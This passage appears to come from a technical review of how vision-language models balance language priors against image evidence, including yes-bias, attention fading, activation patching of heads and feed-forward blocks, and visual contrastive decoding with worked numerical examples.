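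Chan and colleagues trace this bias to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones, with weights that sum to one. Earlier studies found that over 70% of the weight often goes to the tokens before the image, which are mainly a start marker and a fixed system message. Chan and colleagues moved all of this weight to the image and the question in the last 8 of LLaVA's 32 layers. On HallusionBench, the share of yes answers fell from 89.8% to 59.6%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. On MME, where the model already answered no too often, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%.

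Moving the weight to the question alone gave 58.0% accuracy on HallusionBench, compared with 51.5% for moving it to the image alone. This suggests that neglect of the image is not the whole cause of the bias. Always answering no would have scored 57.8%, but the altered model had not simply switched to that default, because it answered both questions correctly in 23.3% of the yes/no pairs, up from 9.8%.

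Chan and colleagues suggest that the misplaced attention leaves the model with a coarse summary of the scene, and that the model says yes when this summary isn't enough to answer the question. Their intervention shows that attention in the late layers affects how often the model says yes, but not how the model came to favor that answer. They note that earlier work had only tentatively suggested unbalanced training data as a cause.

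The lean toward "yes" or "no" also varies between models. On the images with covered objects, where half of the correct answers are "yes", Li, Zhou and colleagues' results correspond to yes-rates of 47%, 59% and 65% for the versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Training can reverse the lean. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL leaned toward "yes" on NaturalBench, while versions with additional preference tuning answered "no" more often than "yes". The set-up also seems to matter. Chan and colleagues measured a yes-rate of 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random split, where Yin and colleagues had measured 39.2%.

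### Does the image's influence fade as the text grows?

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, had LLaVA write captions for MSCOCO images. At each token, they compared the model's probabilities with the image (*p*) and without it (*q*), keeping the caption so far in the input both times. Their measure was the Hellinger distance:

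*H*(*p*, *q*) = √(Σ(√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²) / √2

The distance between the two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no possible tokens. As the captions grew longer, the distance shrank and the number of invented objects rose.

The fading isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that has written "peanut bu" needs no image to finish the word. A caption also carries information about the image, so once it mentions a kitchen, the model can correctly predict a good deal from the text. Captions often start with the obvious objects, which may leave the doubtful ones for the end. Rohrbach and colleagues had found a similar pattern in short captions, where invented objects came on average at the sixth word of nine, but they saw no clear relationship between a model's average caption length and how much it hallucinated.

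Models that reason at length before answering show a similar decline in attention to the image. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) marked the relevant part of the image for 900 questions and tested three reasoning models. Attention to the marked regions fell by 53% to 91% between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer. Some decline is expected, because attention weights sum to one and the growing text takes a share of them. Confident answers with little attention to the image were risky in tasks where the model had to keep referring to it, but not in symbolic problems.

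Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested the effect by intervention. They deleted all image tokens from the model's memory after it had written a set number of tokens, and let it finish without them. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Deleted at token 50 | At token 100 | At token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
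| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% |

Many answers were probably complete by token 200, which would explain some of the recovery. But on HallusionBench, the deletion at token 50 affected most answers and still did not hurt performance. The remaining tokens could have carried the visual information by then. On the logic puzzles, the models clearly still needed the image well into the answer.

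None of this proves that fading attention causes false statements. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports a statistical association between the two in long answers. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, and paid less attention to the image. But when the researchers varied the length of the reasoning, accuracy first rose with length and then fell, so extra text does not always hurt. The content of the reasoning also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found that invented material appeared mainly in steps where the model reasoned by association.

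### When the prior is right

Language priors also help models understand images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with language models of five sizes, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text before they became vision-language models. Models trained on more text generally did better on visual tasks, though the pattern varied by type of task.

Bayes' rule correctly weighs a prior against an image by multiplying the prior odds by the odds from the visual evidence. If 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, the prior odds are 19 to 1 for yellow. If a blurred photograph favors green by 5 to 1, yellow is still the better answer, at 3.8 to 1. If a sharp photograph favors green by 100 to 1, the answer should be green, at about 5.3 to 1. A model that counted the prior twice would still favor yellow for the sharp photograph, by about 3.6 to 1,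 and would get the green banana wrong. The prior that was useful for the blurred photograph causes this error because the model gives it too much weight.

Real models adjust this weight in the right direction, but not far enough. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, six vision-language models relied less on whichever source was less reliable, the image or the text, but made only 11% to 82% of the ideal adjustment. Many answers copied the text.

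## How does a model settle a conflict between image and prior?

A model that labels a blue banana "yellow" either failed to detect the blue or detected it and still followed the prior. A better image encoder would help only in the first case.

### Failing to see or being outweighed

For colors, the evidence mostly favors the second explanation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could recover the color with probes whether or not the model answered correctly. They also ran their ten models on a normal and a recolored version of each picture and measured the distance between the internal vectors. If the errors came from poor perception, this distance should be smaller on the pictures a model got wrong. Six models showed no clear difference, and in three the distance was larger on the errors. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B fit the prediction, with a distance 20% larger on the pictures it got right. That comparison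 includes only 33 errors, but much of the research on hallucination uses this model, so weak perception could matter more in published results than the other nine models suggest.

For objects, the evidence is much thinner. The encoder test by Ren and colleagues had mixed results. CLIP detected nearly all the objects that LLaVA-1.5 had missed, but it also wrongly detected most of the ones that LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated.

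*When Words Speak Louder than Images* compares a model's final answer with its answers to simpler questions about the same picture. Each item is a caption with a missing word. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption omits the women's sport. A model without the picture may fill in "volleyball". The researchers then show the picture and ask whether anyone is playing soccer, whether the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the reverse is true.

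The table covers items for which the model chose a wrong word without the picture. In each cell, the first figure is for items where the model kept that word after receiving the picture, and the second is for items where it switched to the right one.

| Model | Confirms the activity or object | Confirms the true relations | Rejects the false relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% / 98.7% | 87.5% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 59.8% |
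| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% / 78.2% | 74.4% / 89.4% | 25.6% / 57.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% / 93.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% | 25.0% / 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% / 95.4% | 83.8% / 97.5% | 29.7% / 61.1% |

The correct answer is always yes in the first two columns and always no in the third. A model that answered yes to everything would score 100%, 100% and 0%, so the high scores in the first two columns are weak evidence of good perception. But a constant bias toward yes can't explain the gap of about 34 points between the two groups in the third column. When the models kept the wrong word, they usually also answered yes to a false statement about the picture. Either they had misread the scene or the prior had influenced the simpler answers too.

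When a model got all the simpler questions right, it also chose the right final word 90% to 98% of the time. For all five models, accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower on items where the model, without the picture, had preferred the wrong word by at least 99 to 1, although some groups had only about 50 items. A model can evidently read a scene correctly and still follow its language prior, but this accounts for a small share of the errors on this task.

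### Combining a passage with a picture

Multiplying odds, as Bayes' rule does, is the same as adding their logarithms. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models combine text and images in this way. They collected 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supports one answer and a passage of text that supports another. They blurred the picture to six different degrees and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in the passage with random ones, then measured how four open models' preferences changed. Their rule is:

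*s* = βₜ*E*ₜ + βᵥ*E*ᵥ + *s*₀

Here *s* is the log-odds that the model gives the passage's answer rather than the picture's, so a positive *s* means the model favors the passage. The prior, *s*₀, is the value of *s* when the model has only the question. *E*ₜ is the change in *s* when the model also gets the passage alone, and *E*ᵥ is the change when it also gets the picture alone. *E*ᵥ is usually negative because the picture supports the other answer.

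The weights βₜ and βᵥ measure how much of each change remains when the model has both sources. If both weights equal 1, the rule is Bayes' rule for two independent sources. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, and they call the rule biased because the weights can differ from 1 and from each other.

A model can give a picture more weight than a text passage and still follow the passage, if the passage is much stronger evidence. Suppose the question alone favors neither answer, the passage alone changes the log-odds by +4 (about 55 to 1 for its answer), and the picture alone changes them by −2 (about 7 to 1 for the other answer). If the model gives the passage a weight of 0.6 and the picture a weight of 1, the total is 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4, so the model favors the passage's answer by about 1.5 to 1.

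The results for Qwen3.5-4B follow this pattern:

| Dataset | Weight on text ÷ weight on picture | Strength of text ÷ strength of picture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 0.66 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 0.56 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| RealworldQA (real-world scenes) | 0.68 | 2.88 | 1.94 |

The model gave the picture more weight on all three datasets. But the product, which measures the text's contribution relative to the picture's, rose from slightly below 1 on documents to almost 2 on real-world scenes. The model's behavior changed accordingly, from favoring the picture to favoring the text.

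With undamaged inputs, the passage was stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. A passage can state the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from an image. This difference could explain results like those of *Words or Vision*, in which most models followed false text more than half the time, even if the models have no general preference for text.

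Barua and colleagues fitted the rule's weights to cases where at most one source was degraded, then used the rule to predict the models' preferences on new questions where both were. It explained 69% to 86% of the variance in those preferences. A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models seem to blend the two sources. The same weights worked almost as well when the sources were degraded in other ways, such as by blacking out parts of the image.

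This experiment is weaker evidence about language priors, because the misleading information was in a passage the model had just been given. The prior enters the rule only through *s*₀, which the researchers measured but did not vary. When they let its weight differ from 1, it stayed close to 1 for three models but was 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B. On these questions, that model relied on its prior less than Bayes' rule requires.

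### Image clarity and prior strength

Vankadaru and DuTell applied a similar idea to priors that come from training. They started with the 500 strange scenes in WHOOPS-AHA and kept those on which a model preferred the usual answer when it had no image, which left about 400 per model. In their terms, the image wins if the model then gives the answer that the image supports. With clean images, this happened on 64% to 82% of the items, depending on which of eleven open models they used. They then degraded the images with blur and noise and fitted this formula for each model:

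log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* · log τ − *b* · π + *c*

*P* is the probability that the image wins, so the left side is the log-odds of a win. The clarity of the image, τ, is 1 for a clean image and 1/(1 + σ²) for an image with a blur of width σ, and noise has a similar formula. The strength of the prior, π, is the logit of the prior's answer minus the logit of the image's answer when the image is removed, compared with the average item. The weights *a* and *b* show how much clarity and prior strength matter, and *c* sets the log-odds for a clean image and an average prior.

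For LLaVA-1.5, *a* was 0.31 and *b* was 0.22, and the image won on 73% of the clean items. Taking 73% as the rate for an average prior gives these approximate predictions:

| | Average prior | Prior 2 logits stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 73% | 64% |
| Blur of width 4 | 53% | 42% |

Both weights were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models, but on Gemma-3 the effect of prior strength was uncertain. The two effects also appear to be independent. In the seven fits where the researchers applied the blur at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. On three LLaVA models, they also strengthened or weakened the prior directly by adding words before the statement, and the answers shifted as expected.

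Blurring the full-size picture had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP, because these models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels before processing it, which removes most of the blur. Their weight on clarity was close to zero with full-size blur, but 0.31 to 0.33 when the researchers applied the blur after shrinking. Any experiment that degrades images needs to check that the degradation remains after resizing.

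The formula predicts individual answers poorly. Clarity and prior strength together explain only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the actual outcomes. Given one item where the model followed the image and one where it didn't, the formula would assign the first a higher probability of following the image only 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

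Barua and colleagues' much better fit is consistent with this. They measured how strongly each picture and each passage affected the model on its own, while the clarity term here depends only on the amount of blur. An unblurred picture gets a τ of 1 whether the eagle in it is tiny and half-hidden or large and obvious. Models may combine evidence by a fairly simple rule even though its strength varies greatly from picture to picture.

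### The path from the image to the answer

Most of the image's influence comes from the object that contradicts the prior, such as an eagle on a pirate's shoulder instead of a parrot. Vankadaru and DuTell edited such objects and measured the margin, the logit of the image's answer minus the logit of the prior's answer. Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. Graying out an area of the same size elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13.

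Making the object clearer helped only when the picture had lost detail. The researchers had predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would make models follow the image more often, but the prediction failed on all nine models they tested. Cropping the picture to the object made eight of the nine follow the image less often, perhaps because the crop removed context that the question referred to. On heavily blurred pictures, though, restoring only the object raised the rate at which models followed the image by 10 to 35 points.

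Researchers use activation patching to trace evidence through the model. They run the model on two versions of an input and save the internal vectors from one run. They then repeat the other run, replacing its vectors at chosen layers and token positions with the saved ones. If the answer changes, the vectors at those layers and positions carry information that affects the answer.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used pairs of images, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Partway through the run on the blue banana, they replaced the model's vectors with those from the run on the yellow one. Replacing the vectors at every token position switched 60% to 84% of the answers to the usual color. Replacing only those at the text tokens switched at most 2%, while replacing only those at the image tokens produced at least 70% of the full effect in every model, and nearly all of it in most. So at that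 depth, the color information was still mainly in the image tokens.

This result doesn't show how a prior overrides an image. The inserted vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that read them accurately would also answer "yellow".

Vankadaru and DuTell patched in vectors from a grayscale copy of the picture, which removes the color evidence without supplying the prior's answer. They divided each model's layers into eight bands. In each band, they replaced the vectors either at the image tokens or at the answer position, which is the last token before the model replies, and measured how much of the grayscale copy's effect this reproduced. Llama-3.2 takes in the image without placing image tokens in the sequence, but the same change was visible there.

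In the first band, replacing the image vectors reproduced the whole effect, and replacing the vector at the answer position reproduced none of it. In late layers, the pattern was reversed. Some reversal is inevitable, since the evidence starts in the image and the model reads its answer from the last position. The informative result is the depth at which the two replacements had equal effects, between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 17 to 24 in a 32-layer model. This depth probably also explains why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could switch almost no answers by replacing the last token alone, since they mostly replaced it at earlier layers, before the evidence had reached that position.

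The route differs between models. When Vankadaru and DuTell replaced the grayscale copy with a different picture of the same scene, almost none of the effect passed through the question's tokens in Fuyu, but more than half did in Gemma-3. The crossing depth also depended on which picture they used, but for a given model it was nearly the same whether or not the image contradicted the prior. Prior override seems to happen on the path the model normally uses to process images, without a separate mechanism for conflicts.

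### Removing and amplifying attention heads

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the conflict items to choose the 20 heads in each model that most raised the logit of the answer supported by the image. They then tested those heads on the other half.

Replacing a head's output at the answer position with its average output removes that head's contribution. In seven of the eight architectures, doing this to all 20 selected heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Removing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. Gemma-3 was again the exception, at 1.8%, although selecting the heads differently worked better there. In the other architectures, most of the selected heads came after the crossing depth, where they could write the evidence into the answer.

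The researchers also amplified the heads by tripling each output's distance from its average. This recovered 12% to 33% of the items on which the model had followed the prior. They conclude that the image's influence is easier to remove than to restore, but these two ranges don't show that. The ranges overlap, and they are percentages of different groups. There is also no obvious way to match the size of a removal to that of an amplification.

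Other results support their conclusion better. On ViLP, a second set of conflict items, amplifying the chosen heads beat amplifying random ones on only five of nine models. It also reversed more correct, image-based answers than the researchers' limit allowed. Editing the pictures showed the same asymmetry, since blurring an object hurt but sharpening it did not help.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had modest success with a different edit. They computed the average difference between a model's vectors for recolored and normal pictures, then added it to the model's vectors in later runs. This edit and a more selective version of it raised accuracy on recolored pictures by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. Both worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, the gain was 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 at the layer where the image's answer normally overtakes the prior's. An edit at the layer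 where researchers can see the outcome of the conflict may come too late to change it.

#### Heads that supply the usual answer

The heads in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* have the opposite effect. The researchers asked models what color a recolored object was in the picture and what color such objects usually are. They kept the pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, then looked for heads that affected which color it gave. They classified 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads as important, most of them in the second half of the network.

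The researchers set to zero the outputs of the heads that promoted the requested kind of answer. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual color, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to answer from the prior.

That conclusion may depend on the prompt. The word "usually" is an instruction to answer from general knowledge, so the heads may carry out that instruction and play little part when a model calls a blue banana "yellow" by mistake. The researchers acknowledge this problem and, as a check, kept the prompt the same and varied the image. Removing the heads found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, which still supports an asymmetry, but a smaller one. They also found most of the same heads on scenes from WHOOPS!, although those tests had only 17 to 33 usable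 items per model.

### Do feed-forward blocks supply the prior?

In each layer, a feed-forward block follows the attention step and transforms each token's vector separately. Earlier research found that these blocks store much of a language model's factual knowledge, so they are a plausible source of priors.

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, tried to measure how each part affects the answer. They applied the model's output layer to the vectors just before and just after each attention step and each feed-forward block. The change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the wrong answer's logit shows which way that part pushed. They did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 questions from POPE's adversarial split:

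| | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct answers | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| 10 wrong answers | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

On average, attention pushed toward the correct answer whether the model was right or wrong. The feed-forward blocks pushed toward it when the model was right and away from it when the model was wrong, most strongly in layers 16 to 22. Guo and colleagues conclude that these blocks are the source of language priors and can override the information attention has gathered from the image.

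The experiment doesn't establish this. It includes only ten errors, and the researchers never ran the model without the image, so they don't know its prior for any of the questions. An error could also come from misreading the picture. And when the model answers wrongly, at least one of its parts will normally have made that answer more likely.

The blocks in layers 16 to 22 may instead simply strengthen whichever answer is ahead when the information reaches them. They pushed much harder toward the right answer when the model was right than toward the wrong one when it was wrong. Their location also fits this interpretation, since they are 50% to 69% of the way through the network, and Vankadaru and DuTell put the crossing at 58% for this model.

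An intervention also gave the theory little support. Weakening the block at layer 18 by 60% raised accuracy on adversarial questions about MSCOCO images only from 85.1% to 85.2%, and lowered it from 80.4% to 79.5% on those from another dataset, A-OKVQA. Adversarial questions target co-occurrence bias, so if the block were the source of that bias, weakening it should have helped more.

The accounts based on heads and on feed-forward blocks are mostly compatible. Heads could bring evidence to the answer position while the blocks add stored associations or amplify the leading answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* supports a similar division. Disabling important feed-forward blocks changed 11% to 74% of the answers about usual colors, but disabling the heads generally had a stronger effect. The researchers therefore see the blocks mainly as amplifiers.

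The accounts conflict over where the prior comes from. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the feed-forward blocks alone, while *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* finds that a model also needs certain attention heads to answer from the prior. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* attributes errors to parts of the model that rely too heavily on learned language habits, not just to insufficient attention to the image. A more direct test would measure the prior without the image, then disable the heads and the blocks separately on questions where the model wrongly gives the prior's answer.

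### Ordinary photographs

Many of these experiments used strange or recolored images. Vankadaru and DuTell repeated some of theirs on NaturalBench, which pairs each yes/no question with two ordinary photographs, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. Whatever a model answers without an image is therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. Three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate on the photographs that contradicted their image-free answer.

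The researchers' method for predicting which answer the model would choose carried over well. It compares the two possible answers at a layer about 60% of the way through the network. Across all the conflicts, it ranked a random pair of outcomes correctly 88% to 98% of the time, after a correction for the model's general lean toward yes or no.

The special role of the contradicting object did not carry over. Turning the relevant object gray affected the answer about as much as turning everything else gray, probably because the model's answer without an image was mostly a default yes or no rather than an expectation about that object. The object's special role partly returned on questions about a single object.

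The corrections failed too. Steering the models' attention barely changed accuracy on the conflicting photographs. The researchers also edited the models' internal vectors along a direction associated with the answer given without an image. This made the models less likely to give that answer, even when it was correct. Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 13.6 points when the photograph contradicted the answer, but fell by 2.9 to 11.8 points when the photograph agreed with it. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

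## How does visual contrastive decoding work?

Visual contrastive decoding tries to keep language priors from overriding the image, without changing the model. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy, and the method favors tokens that score higher with the real image. Leng and colleagues introduced it in 2023, adapting an idea from text generation. A closely related method is used in image generation.

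### Two earlier methods

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to keep text-only language models from producing the repetitive text that results when decoding always searches for the most probable continuation. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a token that a small model also favors may reflect one of these faults. They therefore score each token as log *p*(large model) − log *p*(small model).

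In one example, the large model favored repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from the text. It gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast strongly favored "1961".

On its own, this score fails in two ways. It penalizes tokens to which the small model gives a high probability, even though the small model is usually right about simple things. After the fragment "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score was close to zero and bad continuations scored higher. The score can also favor nonsense. In the Hawaii example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it one nearly 40,000 times lower, so it got the highest score.

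Li, Holtzman and colleagues fixed both problems by considering only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top token. This rule discards "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only "orn".

The choice of weak model also matters. A bigger difference in size between the two models gave better text, but only up to a point. Using an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, made the text worse because it made so many errors of its own that it no longer revealed the large model's errors. A very noisy image could cause the same problem in visual contrastive decoding.

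The relative in image generation is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, predicting at each step what the noise is. To generate a picture of a malamute, a breed of dog, the model makes one prediction with the label "malamute" and one without it, then combines them:

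(1 + *w*) × (prediction with label) − *w* × (prediction without label)

A larger *w* produces pictures that fit the label more clearly but vary less. Visual contrastive decoding uses the same formula, with the image in place of the label. But Ho and Salimans randomly drop the label during training so that their model learns to predict without it. Visual contrastive decoding uses existing models without this training, so a model's output on a noisy image may not be a good estimate of its language prior.

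### What noise does to the answers

The method rests on the premise that noise makes a model rely more on language priors and co-occurrence bias. For the black banana, Leng and colleagues give these logits:

| | black | dark | green | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 16.72 | 14.45 | 12.30 | 11.27 |
| Noisy image | 12.57 | 11.84 | 13.57 | 14.74 |

With the original image, the model favored "black" over "yellow" by 5.45 logits, or about 230 to 1. With the noisy image, it favored "yellow" by 2.17 logits, or about 9 to 1. This fits the premise well, but the model was already right with the original image, so there was no error to correct.

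Leng and colleagues also counted the objects that models invented for MSCOCO images, with and without noise added to the images. With noise, the models invented more of the objects that are most frequent in the dataset, and more of those that often appear with dining tables, such as cups and bottles. The published charts cover only these common objects. Without rare objects for comparison, they don't show whether noise strengthens co-occurrence bias in particular or increases invented objects of every kind.

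In a third test, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE fell as noise was added to the images, which the visual contrastive decoding paper interprets as worsening hallucination. The drop alone doesn't establish that, because accuracy also falls when a model misses objects that are in the image. A model that answered "no" to every question would score 50% without hallucinating any objects.

#### How the noise is made

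To make the noisy copy, Leng and colleagues use the process that diffusion models learn to reverse. It starts with the original image, *v*₀, and repeats a small step *T* times:

*v*ₜ = √(1 − γ) · *v*ₜ₋₁ + √γ · ε

Here ε is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each step fades the picture slightly and adds a little noise, and γ controls how much. All *T* steps together are equivalent to a single one:

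*v*_T = (1 − γ)^(*T*/2) · *v*₀ + √(1 − (1 − γ)^*T*) · ε

The factor in front of *v*₀ is the share of the original signal that remains. Leng and colleagues used 999 steps for POPE and 500 for MME, and report γ as 0.1.

These numbers are inconsistent. With γ at 0.1, 59% of the signal remains after 10 steps, 7% after 50 and less than 0.003% after 200. Images with 200, 500 and 999 steps would all be effectively pure noise, and the model should respond to them the same way. Yet Leng and colleagues report that the effects kept growing over this range, so the experiments probably added much less noise per step than the formula implies. In the method's code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), the noise function takes only the image and the number of steps as inputs, not γ.

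The code adds noise to the processed image that goes into the model, so later resizing can't remove it. Resizing did remove most of the blur in some of Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments.

### The decoding rule

For each candidate token *y*, the model produces one logit in the clean pass and another in the contrast pass. Both passes use the same question and the same reply so far, and only the image differs. The new probabilities are:

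*p*_new(*y*) = softmax[(1 + α) · logit_clean(*y*) − α · logit_contrast(*y*)]

The contrast strength, α, is 1 by default, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. The rule is easier to understand in terms of probabilities. Within one pass, a token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants. The logits can therefore be replaced with log-probabilities, which gives:

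*p*_new(*y*) ∝ *p*_clean(*y*)^(1+α) / *p*_contrast(*y*)^α = *p*_clean(*y*) · (*p*_clean(*y*) / *p*_contrast(*y*))^α

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. The rule multiplies each token's ordinary probability by a factor that is above 1 if the token is more probable with the real image than with the noisy one, and below 1 if it is less probable. After the division, a token's probability is higher than before only if its factor is larger than the average of all the tokens' factors, weighted by their ordinary probabilities.

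#### Does it subtract the prior?

It is natural to think of the method as subtracting the language prior, but in the simplest case the prior keeps its full weight. Suppose there are two possible answers. Let *P* be the log-odds from the prior and *E* the log-odds from the visual evidence, and suppose the model gives that evidence a weight of *k*. The clean pass then gives *P* + *kE*. If noise removes all the visual evidence and changes nothing else, the contrast pass gives *P*. The rule combines them as follows:

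(1 + α)(*P* + *kE*) − α*P* = *P* + (1 + α)*kE*

Visual contrastive decoding leaves the prior at full strength and multiplies the weight of the visual evidence by 1 + α. When α is 1, the visual evidence counts double, which is exactly right for a model that gives the image half the weight it should, but makes a model that already weighs the two correctly rely too much on the image. In the earlier example of the blurred banana photograph, yellow was the better answer, but counting the photograph's 5-to-1 evidence for green twice would make the model favor green by about 1.3 to 1.

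Visual contrastive decoding reduces the weight of the prior itself only if the prior is stronger in the contrast pass than in the clean pass. That depends on whether noise strengthens the prior, as Leng and colleagues believe, or only hides the image.

#### The plausibility constraint

Leng and colleagues took over the rule that removes "NetMessage". A token stays in the running only if

*p*_clean(*y*) ≥ β · (probability of the top token in the clean pass)

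The default for β is 0.1. A tenth of the probability corresponds to a gap of 2.3 logits, so the method discards every token that is more than 2.3 logits behind the leader before the contrast can affect it. This has two consequences:

- If the top token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of it. The top token is then certain, whatever the contrast pass gives.
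- If the prior's answer leads the correct answer by more than 2.3 logits in the clean pass, the method discards the correct answer. It can therefore correct narrow cases of prior override but not severe ones.

For the black banana, the constraint would remove "yellow" and "green" even without the contrast pass. Of the four colors in the table, only "black" and "dark" would remain, since the logit for "dark" is 2.27 below the logit for "black".

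The defaults are not finely tuned. When Leng and colleagues varied α from 0.25 to 1 on four MME subtasks, the total score stayed between 578 and 592. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it from 592 to 635.

Put together, the method works like this:

1. Add noise to a copy of the image, once, before the reply begins.
2. Run the model on the original image, the question and the reply so far, and record the logits.
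3. Do the same with the noisy copy.
4. Discard every token that fails the plausibility constraint in the clean pass.
5. Combine the two logits of each remaining token and turn the results into probabilities.
6. Choose a token, add it to the reply in both passes, and return to step 2.

Step 6 can use greedy decoding, direct sampling or any other way of choosing from a distribution.

### A worked example

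Suppose a model is describing another black banana, and this time the prior is slightly ahead. The numbers are invented, and α is 1.

| Word | Clean pass | Contrast pass | Clean ÷ contrast | New probability, no constraint | New probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 12% | 18% |
| black | 40% | 10% | 4 | 53% | 80% |
| green | 9% | 19.99% | 0.45 | 1% | 2% |
| purple | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 33% | discarded |

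For "black", the calculation is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6. For "yellow" it is 0.50 × 0.71 = 0.36, for "green" 0.04, and for "purple" 0.01 × 100 = 1. These add up to 3.0, so without the constraint "black" gets 1.6/3.0, or 53%.

As intended, the contrast moves "black" ahead of "yellow", so greedy decoding now writes "black". But under direct sampling, the chance of writing "purple" also rises, from 1% to 33%. "Purple" is improbable in both passes and gains only because it is a hundred times less probable in the contrast pass than in the clean one. Probabilities this small can easily differ by a large factor for reasons unrelated to the picture.

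With the constraint, a word needs a probability of at least 5% in the clean pass, a tenth of the 50% for "yellow". "Purple" is removed, and the other three words share its probability. The constraint alone would not have corrected the answer, because "yellow" would still lead "black" by 50.5% to 40.4%.

The constraint matters even more when the contrast is stronger. When α is 2, "black" gets 96% with the constraint, but "purple" gets 94% without it.

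### When the contrast points the wrong way

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for visual contrastive decoding to help the correct answer gain on a false one. Let Δ be a token's logit in the clean pass minus its logit in the contrast pass. If A is the correct answer and B a false one, the method changes A's lead over B by α(Δ_A − Δ_B). A therefore gains on B only if noise lowers A's logit more than B's, or raises it less. This condition holds in the example, where "black" started 0.22 logits behind "yellow", gained 1.72 and finished 1.50 ahead.

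The usual argument for the method is that this condition normally holds. *MAD* (2026) states that tokens grounded in the image have much higher logits with the clean image than with the degraded one, while hallucinated tokens have similar logits with both. The argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail.

**The method can correct a false answer only if that answer does not depend on the image.** If a model names a dog because it has misread a shadow, the method can make it more confident in the mistake. Suppose the clean pass gives "dog" 50% and "shadow" 40%, and the contrast pass gives them 5% and 10%. "Dog" has dropped more than "shadow" because noise has hidden the shape that the model misread. The method takes the larger drop as evidence that the image supports "dog" and raises it from 50% to 76%.

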